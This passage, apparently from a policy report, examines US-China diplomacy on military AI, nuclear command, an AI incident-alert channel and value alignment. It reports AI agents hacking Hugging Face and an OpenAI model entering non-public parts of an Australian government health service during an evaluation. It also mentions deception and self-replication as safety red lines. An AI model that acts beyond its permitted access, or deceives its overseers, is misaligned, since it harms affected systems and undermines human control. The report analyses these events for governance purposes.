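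| A missile defence fires automatically | Broken, unless switching it on counts as involvement | Allowed, often without the usual senior approval | Acceptable if operators can suspend it |
| A leader reads an AI summary during a nuclear alert | Met | Not covered, because the AI is not part of a weapon | Not covered, for the same reason |

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. He relied on interviews with six intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. Abraham's sources put the program's error rate at about 10 per cent. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

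If Abraham's account is right, a person approved every strike but had almost no chance of catching the program's mistakes. A rule that requires only human involvement would not have helped. A more useful rule would specify what the officer must see, how long he has to decide, and whether he can refuse without being punished for causing delay. Governments could check some of this in their own records, for example by looking at how often officers reject the program's suggestions. If officers almost never reject them, either the program is extremely accurate or the officers are approving strikes without really judging them.

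A warship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so waiting for an officer's approval could sink the ship. The crew exercises control earlier, when it switches on the missile defence system and sets the area the system may fire in and the kinds of object it may fire at. Few people think this is wrong, since the target is normally a missile with nobody inside.

Having human operators does not guarantee human control. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. Strict limits on where and when the system could fire by itself would probably have helped more than an additional operator.

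A human can make the decision to launch a strike, as Biden and Xi wanted, and still rely on an AI system's incomplete account of the evidence. Suppose satellites detect missiles rising from another country, and an AI system summarizes the data in a paragraph for the president, who has perhaps ten minutes to respond. If the paragraph calls an attack "highly likely" but omits that one radar has detected nothing, the president could order a strike without knowing there was reason to doubt the warning.

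On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system that did not use AI reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the error. Petrov's job was to inform the people with authority to launch missiles, which he did not have himself, so a government could replace an officer in his position with software and still keep the Lima pledge.

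The United States has long tried to confirm a missile attack with two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites that detect heat and radars on the ground. Governments could extend this doctrine to AI by promising that no AI summary will be a leader's only source during an alert, and that an officer will show the leader where the sensors disagree. Neither side would have to reveal how its software works. Such a promise would also matter more to China now than it once would have. Foreign specialists long believed that China kept most warheads separate from their missiles and would wait out an attack before retaliating, but the Pentagon now reports that Beijing is moving towards launching on warning.

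### The summits on responsible military AI

Since 2023 the Netherlands, South Korea and other countries have held summits on "Responsible AI in the Military Domain", or REAIM, in search of principles that most armies could accept. The texts have no legal force, and the two largest military powers have gradually stopped endorsing them:

- In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including both China and the United States, supported a general call for responsible use. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia.
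- In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries supported a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". The United States was among them, but China was not.
- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Neither China nor the United States did. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that did.

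In February 2023, the United States launched a political declaration on military AI in The Hague. More than 50 states have joined it, but China has not. The pledge on human control over nuclear weapons was in the first version but was dropped from the one that states joined in November 2023.

At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while an adversary remains free. That explains why support shrank as the texts became more detailed, although relations between Washington and its allies had also worsened by then. It also explains why Lima was different, since only two governments had to agree there and neither thought it would gain much by letting a machine start a nuclear war.

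### Geneva, November 2026

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, diplomats in Geneva were negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could focus on what it lacked. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on binding rules to start in 2026.

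Seven countries, led in public by Brazil, had proposed such negotiations before the meeting, and about 100 supported a binding text. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed it, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). China is not among the opponents named, but the article names only some of them. China can support a treaty more easily than the United States can, as long as the treaty uses something like China's own list of features.

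Russia resisted hardest, and its diplomats have argued for years that the existing laws of war make a new treaty on these weapons unnecessary. The United States and Russia both want more freedom to develop the weapons, according to ABC News. On Thursday of the same week, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of superintelligence, according to *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026).

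Bessent gave his interview on the Friday, while the diplomats were still at work. The United States was claiming an agreement with China that people should always be involved in military decisions, while opposing a binding rule for weapons that choose their own targets. An American lawyer could reconcile these positions by arguing that a person is involved when a commander decides to use the weapon, but most of the 100 states wanted more human involvement than that.

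The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the result in 2028. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The negotiators now have two years in which they must choose between American "judgment", Chinese "control" and a definition of the weapon itself. If they take the Chinese list as it stands, Russia might be able to accept the treaty, because it would give up very little.

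## Misuse and accidents as dangers both sides share

The diplomats in Geneva are trying to limit weapons that governments want to have. China and the United States have found it easier to discuss harm that neither wants, such as a gang using a model to lock a hospital's computers, or an AI agent breaking into a stranger's network because its developer misjudged what the agent could access. In this framing, the danger comes from criminals, terrorists or malfunctions, and both governments are possible victims. The incident channel of September 2026 is based on this framing.

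### Why it suits both governments, and where it fails

Under this framing, Beijing treats AI as a matter for police cooperation, which the two countries already have. In Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi calls joint work against drugs and online fraud very effective, and in the next sentence asks for coordination against AI's safety risks. Tsinghua researchers had also recommended crime and terrorism as topics, in an essay translated by CSIS.

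American officials who dislike regulation can support a warning line because it sets no rules for how companies build anything. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the talks went ahead while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Accidents are also easier to discuss than attacks because nobody meant them to happen.

The framing fails where governments do what criminals do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work. A month earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had accused the American National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. A government that hacks others can warn a rival about criminals in general terms, but it has good reason to say little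 about hacking methods.

It can also be hard to tell who is a criminal, because private hackers may be working for the state. Files leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a private Chinese company, described hacking it had done for police and security agencies. The two governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. China blames the East Turkestan Islamic Movement for violence in Xinjiang, but the United States removed the group from a terrorist list in 2020, saying there was no credible evidence that it still existed. A Chinese request for help against terrorists who use AI might therefore be a request to watch Uyghur exiles.

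Even when both governments fear the same thing, they can blame each other for it. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and called an American lead the best defence, according to AsiaOne. Chinese officials can reply that the best-known AI accidents of 2026 happened at American companies.

### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

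The idea of an emergency line for AI dates from Biden and Xi's meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about it there, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But people who attended the Geneva talks in May 2024 recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. Chinese state media described the same talks as constructive.

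CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes the discussion of AI and cyber issues during Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing as light, and notes that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the contest over technology. According to The Wire China, American media had reported three AI topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Neither government confirmed the list.

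On 19 May, four days after the visit, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The specialist newsletter aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that Bessent ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. The two governments had still announced few details by July.

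AI accidents became harder to dismiss as theoretical in July, when OpenAI agents hacked the American platform Hugging Face. In early September, Xiao urged both governments to move quickly, arguing that a dialogue could not end their competition but could keep it from causing a crisis.

Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) then described plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. Washington wanted to discuss how to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information. But a White House official told Reuters that no AI meeting was planned for mid-September.

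On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan to discuss trade and AI. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, which he presented as a means of communication, not a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Greer said the talks excluded chip export controls, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

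Li called the talks "not bad". Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had AI in its headline but discussed it only in the last sentence, and did not mention the American proposal. On 21 September Beijing still had not said whether it would accept. By the end of that week, both governments had listed the channel among the results of Xi's visit to Washington. Either officials had settled it privately beforehand, or the proposal required so little of Beijing that it was easy to accept.

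### The round due in November

In his speech of 10 November, before the session that both lists had promised, Bessent spoke of exchanging "best practices" for testing models before release. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) used *guifan* (规范), which means norms or specifications. Unlike a best practice, which a company can ignore, a *guifan* may be enforced by inspectors, so Chinese readers may have expected firmer results than Bessent had offered.

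A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date for the session. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing as a topic.

There is no public record that the November round took place as a separate session. Neither the Shenzhen readout nor the reported parts of Bessent's interview the next day mention one, although he was describing the trip's achievements in the interview. No news report of a session seems to have appeared by early December, and neither government seems to have announced that the incident channel is working.

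Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. If so, it produced little. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition". Xi said in Shenzhen that communication between the two sides' teams also had to keep up. He was talking about the whole relationship, but the remark fits the AI dialogue, where the presidents have so far done more in public than their officials.

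### What an incident channel needs

A secure line is easy to install. It is harder to agree in advance who will use it and what a message will mean.

| Part | What the governments have to decide | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | Who answers, at any hour, and with what authority | No office or person named |
| Threshold | How serious an incident must be | "Serious" incidents; the American proposal referred to national security events |
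| Classification | How to grade and describe incidents | Nothing published |
| Duty or option | Whether a government must report or merely may | The published clauses contain no duty |
| Use of reports | What the receiver may do with the information | Nothing published |

The governments have agreed to have a channel for AI incidents, but they have decided almost nothing about how it will work. The contact points should be the easiest detail to settle. The officers on duty would need to understand the technology and be able to reply before their leaders have met. Bessent and He Lifeng can choose such people, but as economic officials they are poorly placed to do the job themselves.

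Public health has a tested threshold for reporting outbreaks. Under World Health Organization rules adopted in 2005, a government assesses an outbreak with four questions, including whether it is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours. For AI, the questions might be whether a system acted outside its developer's control, whether the harm could cross a border, whether it is continuing, and whether the other government could mistake it for an attack.

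China and the United States each have their own scale for classifying cyber incidents. Chinese reporting rules in force since November 2025 have four levels, and American agencies have used a scale from 0 to 5 since 2016. Neither scale was designed for software that chooses its own targets, but officials could start by listing which Chinese level corresponds to which American one.

Nuclear power offers the best model for a duty to report. In April 1986 the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had written a convention that requires a state to report a nuclear accident at once if the radiation could endanger other countries. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could probably win support on the same terms, requiring states to report accidents with civilian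 systems and letting them decide whether to report those with military ones. Bessent's description, as EconoTimes summarises it, is closer to making all reporting optional, since he wanted either side to be able to send a warning.

The rules on how reports may be used may be the hardest to write, because a good incident report explains how a system got in, and other hackers could use that explanation. Chinese rules from 2021 require technology companies to tell the industry ministry about security flaws in their products within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, reported in 2023 that the ministry shared such information with bodies linked to state security. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations. Officials on either side would therefore want the other to promise to use reports only for defence, but would have trouble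 checking that it had kept the promise.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026 a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, where developers publish and download AI models, according to Lim and Kok. If the channel had already existed, Washington would have had to report the attack, because Bessent described a system in which each government reports incidents involving its own models. But OpenAI or Hugging Face would probably have noticed the attack before Washington did, and the plan leaves companies out. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about most critical safety incidents, which is too slow for a channel meant to prevent a misreading in the first hours.

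It is unclear whether the attack would have met the threshold. One American company's software had broken into another American company, and a lawyer in Washington could have called that a domestic matter. On the four questions suggested above, however, the agents had acted outside their developer's control, and the harm could have crossed a border. Chinese companies also publish models on Hugging Face, and developers worldwide download from it. If the agents had corrupted a popular file, people in many countries could have installed it within hours.

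Reporting the incident would have been risky for everyone involved. OpenAI would have had to admit failure to customers and courts. The US government would have told its main rival that an American laboratory could not contain its agents, and might have had to explain how the agents broke in. Beijing might not have believed that the break-in was an accident. But silence could have been worse, because a Chinese company that found several hundred coordinated intruders on its servers and traced them to the United States would have had good reason to suspect an attack.

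An incident in Australia is a clearer case for the channel. EconoTimes reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the government's Medicare statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it found no evidence that anyone had gained access to individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to China's health authorities, an American system would have been inside a Chinese government computer without orders from Washington. A prompt call could have been very useful if someone in Beijing had answered it.

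### Calls that nobody answered

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Middle East war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft flying towards the ship were going only to investigate. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche cited Cold War contacts as an example for AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But he argued that China and the United States still lack shared criteria for when to give a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one.

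The Chinese-American record is worse. The presidents have had a direct line since 1998, but after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. Jiang Zemin, China's president, took Bill Clinton's call a week later. In 2001 American officials again spent hours trying to get through after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

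Better equipment would not have helped, because Chinese officials seldom speak in a crisis before the leadership has settled its position, and they also refuse calls as a form of protest. Some Chinese strategists object to crisis lines in principle because they think the lines encourage risk-taking, as a seat belt encourages a reckless driver. They see the American ships and planes near China's coast as the danger, and think a hotline makes it safer for the United States to send them.

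An AI channel could do better when a government is reporting its own accident, because the receiver only has to read the message and no senior official needs to answer a call. It would help less if Washington needed to ask whether a swarm of Chinese AI agents was an accident or an attack. Someone with authority would have to answer, and Chinese officials in that position have often stayed silent.

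The nearest precedent for this framing is a 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets for its own firms. They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline for cases that needed senior attention. Some security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, which investigators often could not distinguish from commercial theft.

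### Does a channel need trust?

Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two countries do not need to build strategic trust before setting up an alert system. They only have to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told the same reporters that the substance "will come only after mutual trust is built". Chen may have been thinking of more sensitive subjects than an alert system, including the use of AI as a weapon.

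Some American supporters of the dialogue value it mainly as a source of information. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that talks show Washington where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also quotes her asking how Americans could otherwise understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument for persuading sceptics in Congress, but it gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to disclose as little as possible at the next meeting.

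Chinese officials can learn from the talks too. If American companies keep having the most serious accidents, most of the warnings and information will go from Washington to Beijing. That helps explain why Beijing could accept the channel easily, and it gives Washington a reason to keep its reports brief. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could slow even those.

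### Cyberattacks and biological weapons as topics

Official texts in China and the United States describe the risks of AI-aided biological weapons and cyberattacks in similar terms. The first version of China's AI safety framework warned in 2024 that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to make biological weapons, and that it could find and exploit software flaws automatically. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 directs officials to test frontier models for both risks. It also requires institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.

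Cyberattacks are the more urgent subject. Chow links rising concern in both capitals to Anthropic's April release of its Mythos model, which showed unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Attacks also happen daily, so officials would get regular practice using the channel. They could exchange the addresses of servers that criminals use, or details of flaws that companies have already repaired. But neither government will disclose the unrepaired flaws it knows about, how it traces attackers, or what its best models can break into, because each wants to keep those secrets for its own operations.

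Biological misuse ought to be easier to agree on. China and the United States have both joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons completely, so neither can openly claim a right to keep a method of attack for later use. An engineered epidemic would also be hard to confine to one country. In 2021, scientists at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University, working with an international network of academies, produced joint guidelines on responsible biology. Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention using AI.

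Biological risk is already a source of bitter dispute between China and the United States, however. The United States has questioned whether China complies with the Biological Weapons Convention, and each government has suggested that Covid-19 began in the other's country. Some test details would also be dangerous in anyone's hands, because a question that checks whether a model can supply a missing step in making a virus may reveal that step. The two governments could keep the questions secret and still compare how they run such tests and what result would stop a model's release.

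Reports on the American agenda for September mentioned cyberattacks but not biology. Screening DNA orders would be a practical addition, because a customer rejected by an American supplier can try a Chinese one. Officials could agree on which orders and customers to check without sharing any information about their AI models.

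## Alignment, and the question of whose values

China and the United States could screen orders for synthetic DNA without discussing how an AI model should behave. Alignment is harder to discuss because the word covers two problems. The technical problem is getting a system to do what its makers or users intend, which researchers call intent alignment. The moral and political problem is choosing the values the system should serve. A censor in Beijing and a civil liberties lawyer in New York would disagree about what a chatbot should say about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. But both would have a problem if it followed instructions during testing and ignored them afterwards.

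### Sharing methods without sharing values

Rivals have shared safety engineering before. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Sharing them did not require American officials to approve of the Soviet leaders whose authority the locks protected.

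Some AI research is likewise useful on both sides of the political divide. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents a tool for comparing the internal workings of two models. The researchers found a pattern of activity in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that pushed answers towards Chinese Communist Party positions, and one in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushed them towards American exceptionalism. Strengthening either pattern changed the answers of the model it came from but had almost no effect in the other. Engineers in either country could use such a tool to look for signs of deception, regardless of their views on Taiwan's status.

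According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

### When the same method serves a censor

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguished the technical problem of alignment from the moral one in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), but argued that they affect each other. Training a system by rewarding good outcomes, for example, suits moral theories about outcomes better than theories about duties or rights.

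The political version of this objection is that a method that makes a model obey its developer also makes it obey a government that controls the developer. The evidence comes from *Adversarial Alignment* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Minzu University in Beijing. The researchers further trained a Chinese version of Meta's Llama 3 on official news, regulations and other material about sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. They then used three other models to produce 64,238 training examples. An "attacker" wrote provocative questions, an "actor" wrote answers consistent with official positions, and a "critic" removed answers that were evasive or off-message.

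The finished model scored 4.80 out of 5 in Chinese, against 4.40 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 2.86 for GPT-4o. Another AI model marked the answers, giving five points to those that fully matched China's "mainstream values" and only three to neutral ones. All three roles also appear in ordinary safety research, where developers use hostile questions to find weaknesses. Gao and colleagues prepared the attacker with examples from a dataset that other Chinese researchers had built to make models less harmful.

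The best reply is that, although training methods can serve a censor, Chinese developers already have them. Gao and colleagues needed only published techniques and models that anyone can download, so an American refusal to share more would hardly have slowed them. Outsiders can use tests and tools for inspecting models to expose censorship as well as deception, so joint work could concentrate on these and leave out the newest training methods. Training on human feedback, a standard alignment technique, also made models more capable, which Bucknall and colleagues give as another reason for caution about such methods.

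This reply does not remove the moral downside. A badly aligned chatbot sometimes tells a Chinese student what the censor wanted to hide, and better control would prevent that. But the same weakness could let someone else extract instructions for a weapon, and the case for sharing gets stronger as models become more dangerous.

### How *duiqi* entered Chinese research

*Duiqi* is an everyday Chinese word for lining things up, such as text against a margin. Researchers in China were using it for AI by 2023. That year, Yi and Xie wrote about *jiazhiguan duiqi* (价值观对齐), "value alignment", in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, published in a Chinese computing journal. Both worked at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, so an American company's laboratory helped bring the idea to China.

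In October 2023 Jiaming Ji and colleagues, many of them at Peking University, published *AI Alignment*, a broad survey in English. It defined the aim as AI systems that behave "in line with human intentions and values", which combines the problem of getting a system to do what people intend with the question of whose values it should follow. Of the survey's four objectives, robustness, interpretability and controllability mostly concern the problem of intent, while ethicality raises the question of whose values. The survey also separated "forward" alignment, training a system to be aligned, from "backward" alignment, checking the result and governing the system accordingly.

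The term soon spread beyond computer science. Hu and Yan (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Value Alignment in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4 Turbo and Baidu's Ernie 4.0 write 720 comments on major international news stories. They found distinct national values in the two models, with Ernie closer to the outlook China officially promotes. Like many Chinese scholars, they use the phrase "value alignment" rather than just "alignment". An American engineer who proposes a joint project on alignment may be thinking about how to stop models from deceiving people, while a Chinese listener may reasonably ask whose values the models would learn.

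### Symbiosis, harmony and a 45-degree line

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of China's best-known writers on AI ethics, thinks people cannot simply impose their values on a superhuman system. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* that humans and AI shape shared values together. People would still make the final decisions and would use automated checks to find and correct misalignment. The AI would also need a sense of self and empathy, so that it cared about people without being told to. Human values would have to change too as people and AI lived together.

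The argument draws on Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher who died in 1529 and taught that the mind in itself is neither good nor evil. Zeng says that AI contains neither good nor evil before training and acquires both from human data. Developers then use human feedback to try to teach it to tell them apart, but Zeng thinks this fails because a system without a self cannot think or understand.

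This is a minority position, though Zeng is prominent. Many safety specialists would see a self-aware AI as an extra danger, and China's AI safety framework calls for people to stay in control, not to revise their values. Zeng has also worked on more conventional projects, including *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 257,609 rules of behaviour based on the Party's "core socialist values".

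Philosophers have drawn more directly on Confucian and Daoist ideas of harmony, for example in *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), a collection edited by Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute. Confucians distinguish harmony (*he*, 和) from sameness, classically comparing it to a soup in which the cook balances ingredients that remain distinct. Applied to AI, this suggests asking whether a system acts well in its role, as a tutor or nurse would, as well as whether it satisfies one user's wishes. Daoists see people as one part of nature and distrust attempts to force things into shape, so they are less inclined to picture AI as either a slave or a conqueror. *Humanistic Considerations in Value Alignment for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models* criticizes technocratic alignment on related grounds and calls for ending the split between human subject and machine object.

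These accounts are more common among philosophers than among engineers, and they don't represent a single Chinese view. The state also uses the word "harmony" for its own purposes. Xue Lan's expert committee put harmony first in its 2019 AI principles, but internet users had already been using "harmonise" to mean "censor" since Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, made "harmonious society" a slogan.

The roadmap from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, is closer to official thinking. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) imagine a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Ideally, both rise at the same rate, along a 45-degree line. They call the present state "crippled AI" because capability is far ahead of safety. "Red lines", such as self-replication and deception, mark the region of catastrophe, and "yellow lines" are early warnings that a system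 is approaching them.

The roadmap has three layers of techniques. The first fits a model approximately to human values, the second lets people inspect and correct its reasoning, and the third has the model reflect on its own choices. In *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the laboratory put the idea into practice by first improving a model's general abilities and then training it for safety and capability together. The researchers concluded that both can improve at the same time.

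Their result counts against the common belief that safety must make a model less useful, but the 45-degree "law" is more a slogan than a measurement. Nobody has a unit for safety that matches a unit for capability, so changing the scale could make almost any line slope at 45 degrees. It is easy to see why the law appeals in China, where the Party also pairs development with safety. It doesn't require any company to stop development, and it leaves open whose values a model should approximate.

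### What governments require

Governments have been less willing to leave open the question of whose values AI should follow. The Chinese Communist Party's list of core socialist values has 12 items: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. An American could endorse most of these words, but China's 2023 measures on generative AI pair them with bans on, for instance, harming the nation's image.

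In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), that calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told departments how to apply the order. The language models they buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that the guidance reads more like rules for high-risk contracts than a political manifesto.

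| | China's 2023 measures | The American order of 2025 | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values named | Core socialist values | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law |
| Who must comply | Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Companies whose AI reaches the EU market, with duties that depend on risk |
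| Main sanction | Penalties under cybersecurity and data laws | Loss of the contract | Fines |
| How a critic abroad may see it | Censorship | A government deciding which ideology counts as neutral | A social agenda imposed on foreign companies |

The Chinese rule restricts what a model may say more than the other two do. The American order leaves companies free to sell whatever they like to customers outside the federal government. The European law mainly concerns how AI affects people, for instance whether a hiring program discriminates, but its preamble lists diversity and non-discrimination among the principles of trustworthy AI. A company could therefore face a European duty that people in Washington would associate with the ideology described in Trump's order. Vought lets departments ask sellers about any changes made to a model to comply with foreign regulation, which could cover European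 rules as well as Chinese ones.

A Chinese official can fairly ask how an order that condemns one ideology can be neutral. Some Western researchers share the doubt. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found differences between regions, between languages and among American models, and questioned efforts to make models "unbiased". The American requirement still differs greatly from the Chinese one, because an American company can criticise Trump's order in public and keep its chatbot on the market.

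### What experiments have measured

Chinese and American models have similar views on private morality. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten models from each country, 20 times in each condition. One survey had 36 statements about moral intuitions, and the other asked whether 19 actions, such as divorce, were ever justifiable. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second survey, the Chinese models leaned toward American answers only about a tenth less than the American models did. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, brought its answers only slightly closer to those of Chinese people.

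The lean came largely from the models' strong emphasis on care for others and their tolerant answers about homosexuality and casual sex. Haslett and colleagues suspect that English training text and standard training methods are responsible, but they can't be sure because companies are secretive. Their surveys also left out political regimes, the subject Chinese regulators care most about in a model's answers.

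In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from elsewhere, each in 100 separate conversations. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. None of the other five refused more than 3 per cent of the time. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between the Chinese models and the others was much smaller on less sensitive questions, and ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, dated from before the 2023 measures took effect. Both findings suggest that regulation is a cause, although Pan and Xu say that their design cannot prove it.

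Wu and colleagues found the same contrast in a single experiment. They gave seven models 170 situations, each with three possible responses: one based on a Chinese rule, one based on a contrasting rule from an American collection, and a distractor. In situations involving drugs, every model chose the Chinese option at least 97 per cent of the time. In those involving politics, the three Chinese models chose it 80 to 86 per cent of the time and the four American models 25 to 47 per cent. Even among five Chinese volunteers, the rate on politics ranged from 68 to 96 per cent.

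A model's answers also depend on the language of the question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. NIST is an American government body with an interest in the result, but Taiwan AI Labs' *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 using 1,200 questions.

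American models' answers also vary with the language of the question. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* that put the same political questions to models in both languages. Raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. State media in the training data probably contributed, which means a model can absorb some of these values without its developer choosing them. When the researchers trained an older Llama model on just 6,400 state-scripted news items, it gave the answer more favourable to Beijing nearly 80 per cent of the time.

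Outside Chinese politics, a model's country of origin may hardly matter. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models from five countries a Swiss election questionnaire and found no detectable effect of origin on their political position. The measured conflict over values is therefore narrower than people who speak of rival civilisations imply. It is sharpest on the few subjects where the Chinese state tells companies what a model may say, and a joint project on whether models obey a shutdown order would not have to involve those subjects.

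### What officials have signed

Intent alignment has reached the same level as loss of control on the five-level scale. The 2023 Bletchley declaration raised the two issues together, and only weak parallel commitments have followed.

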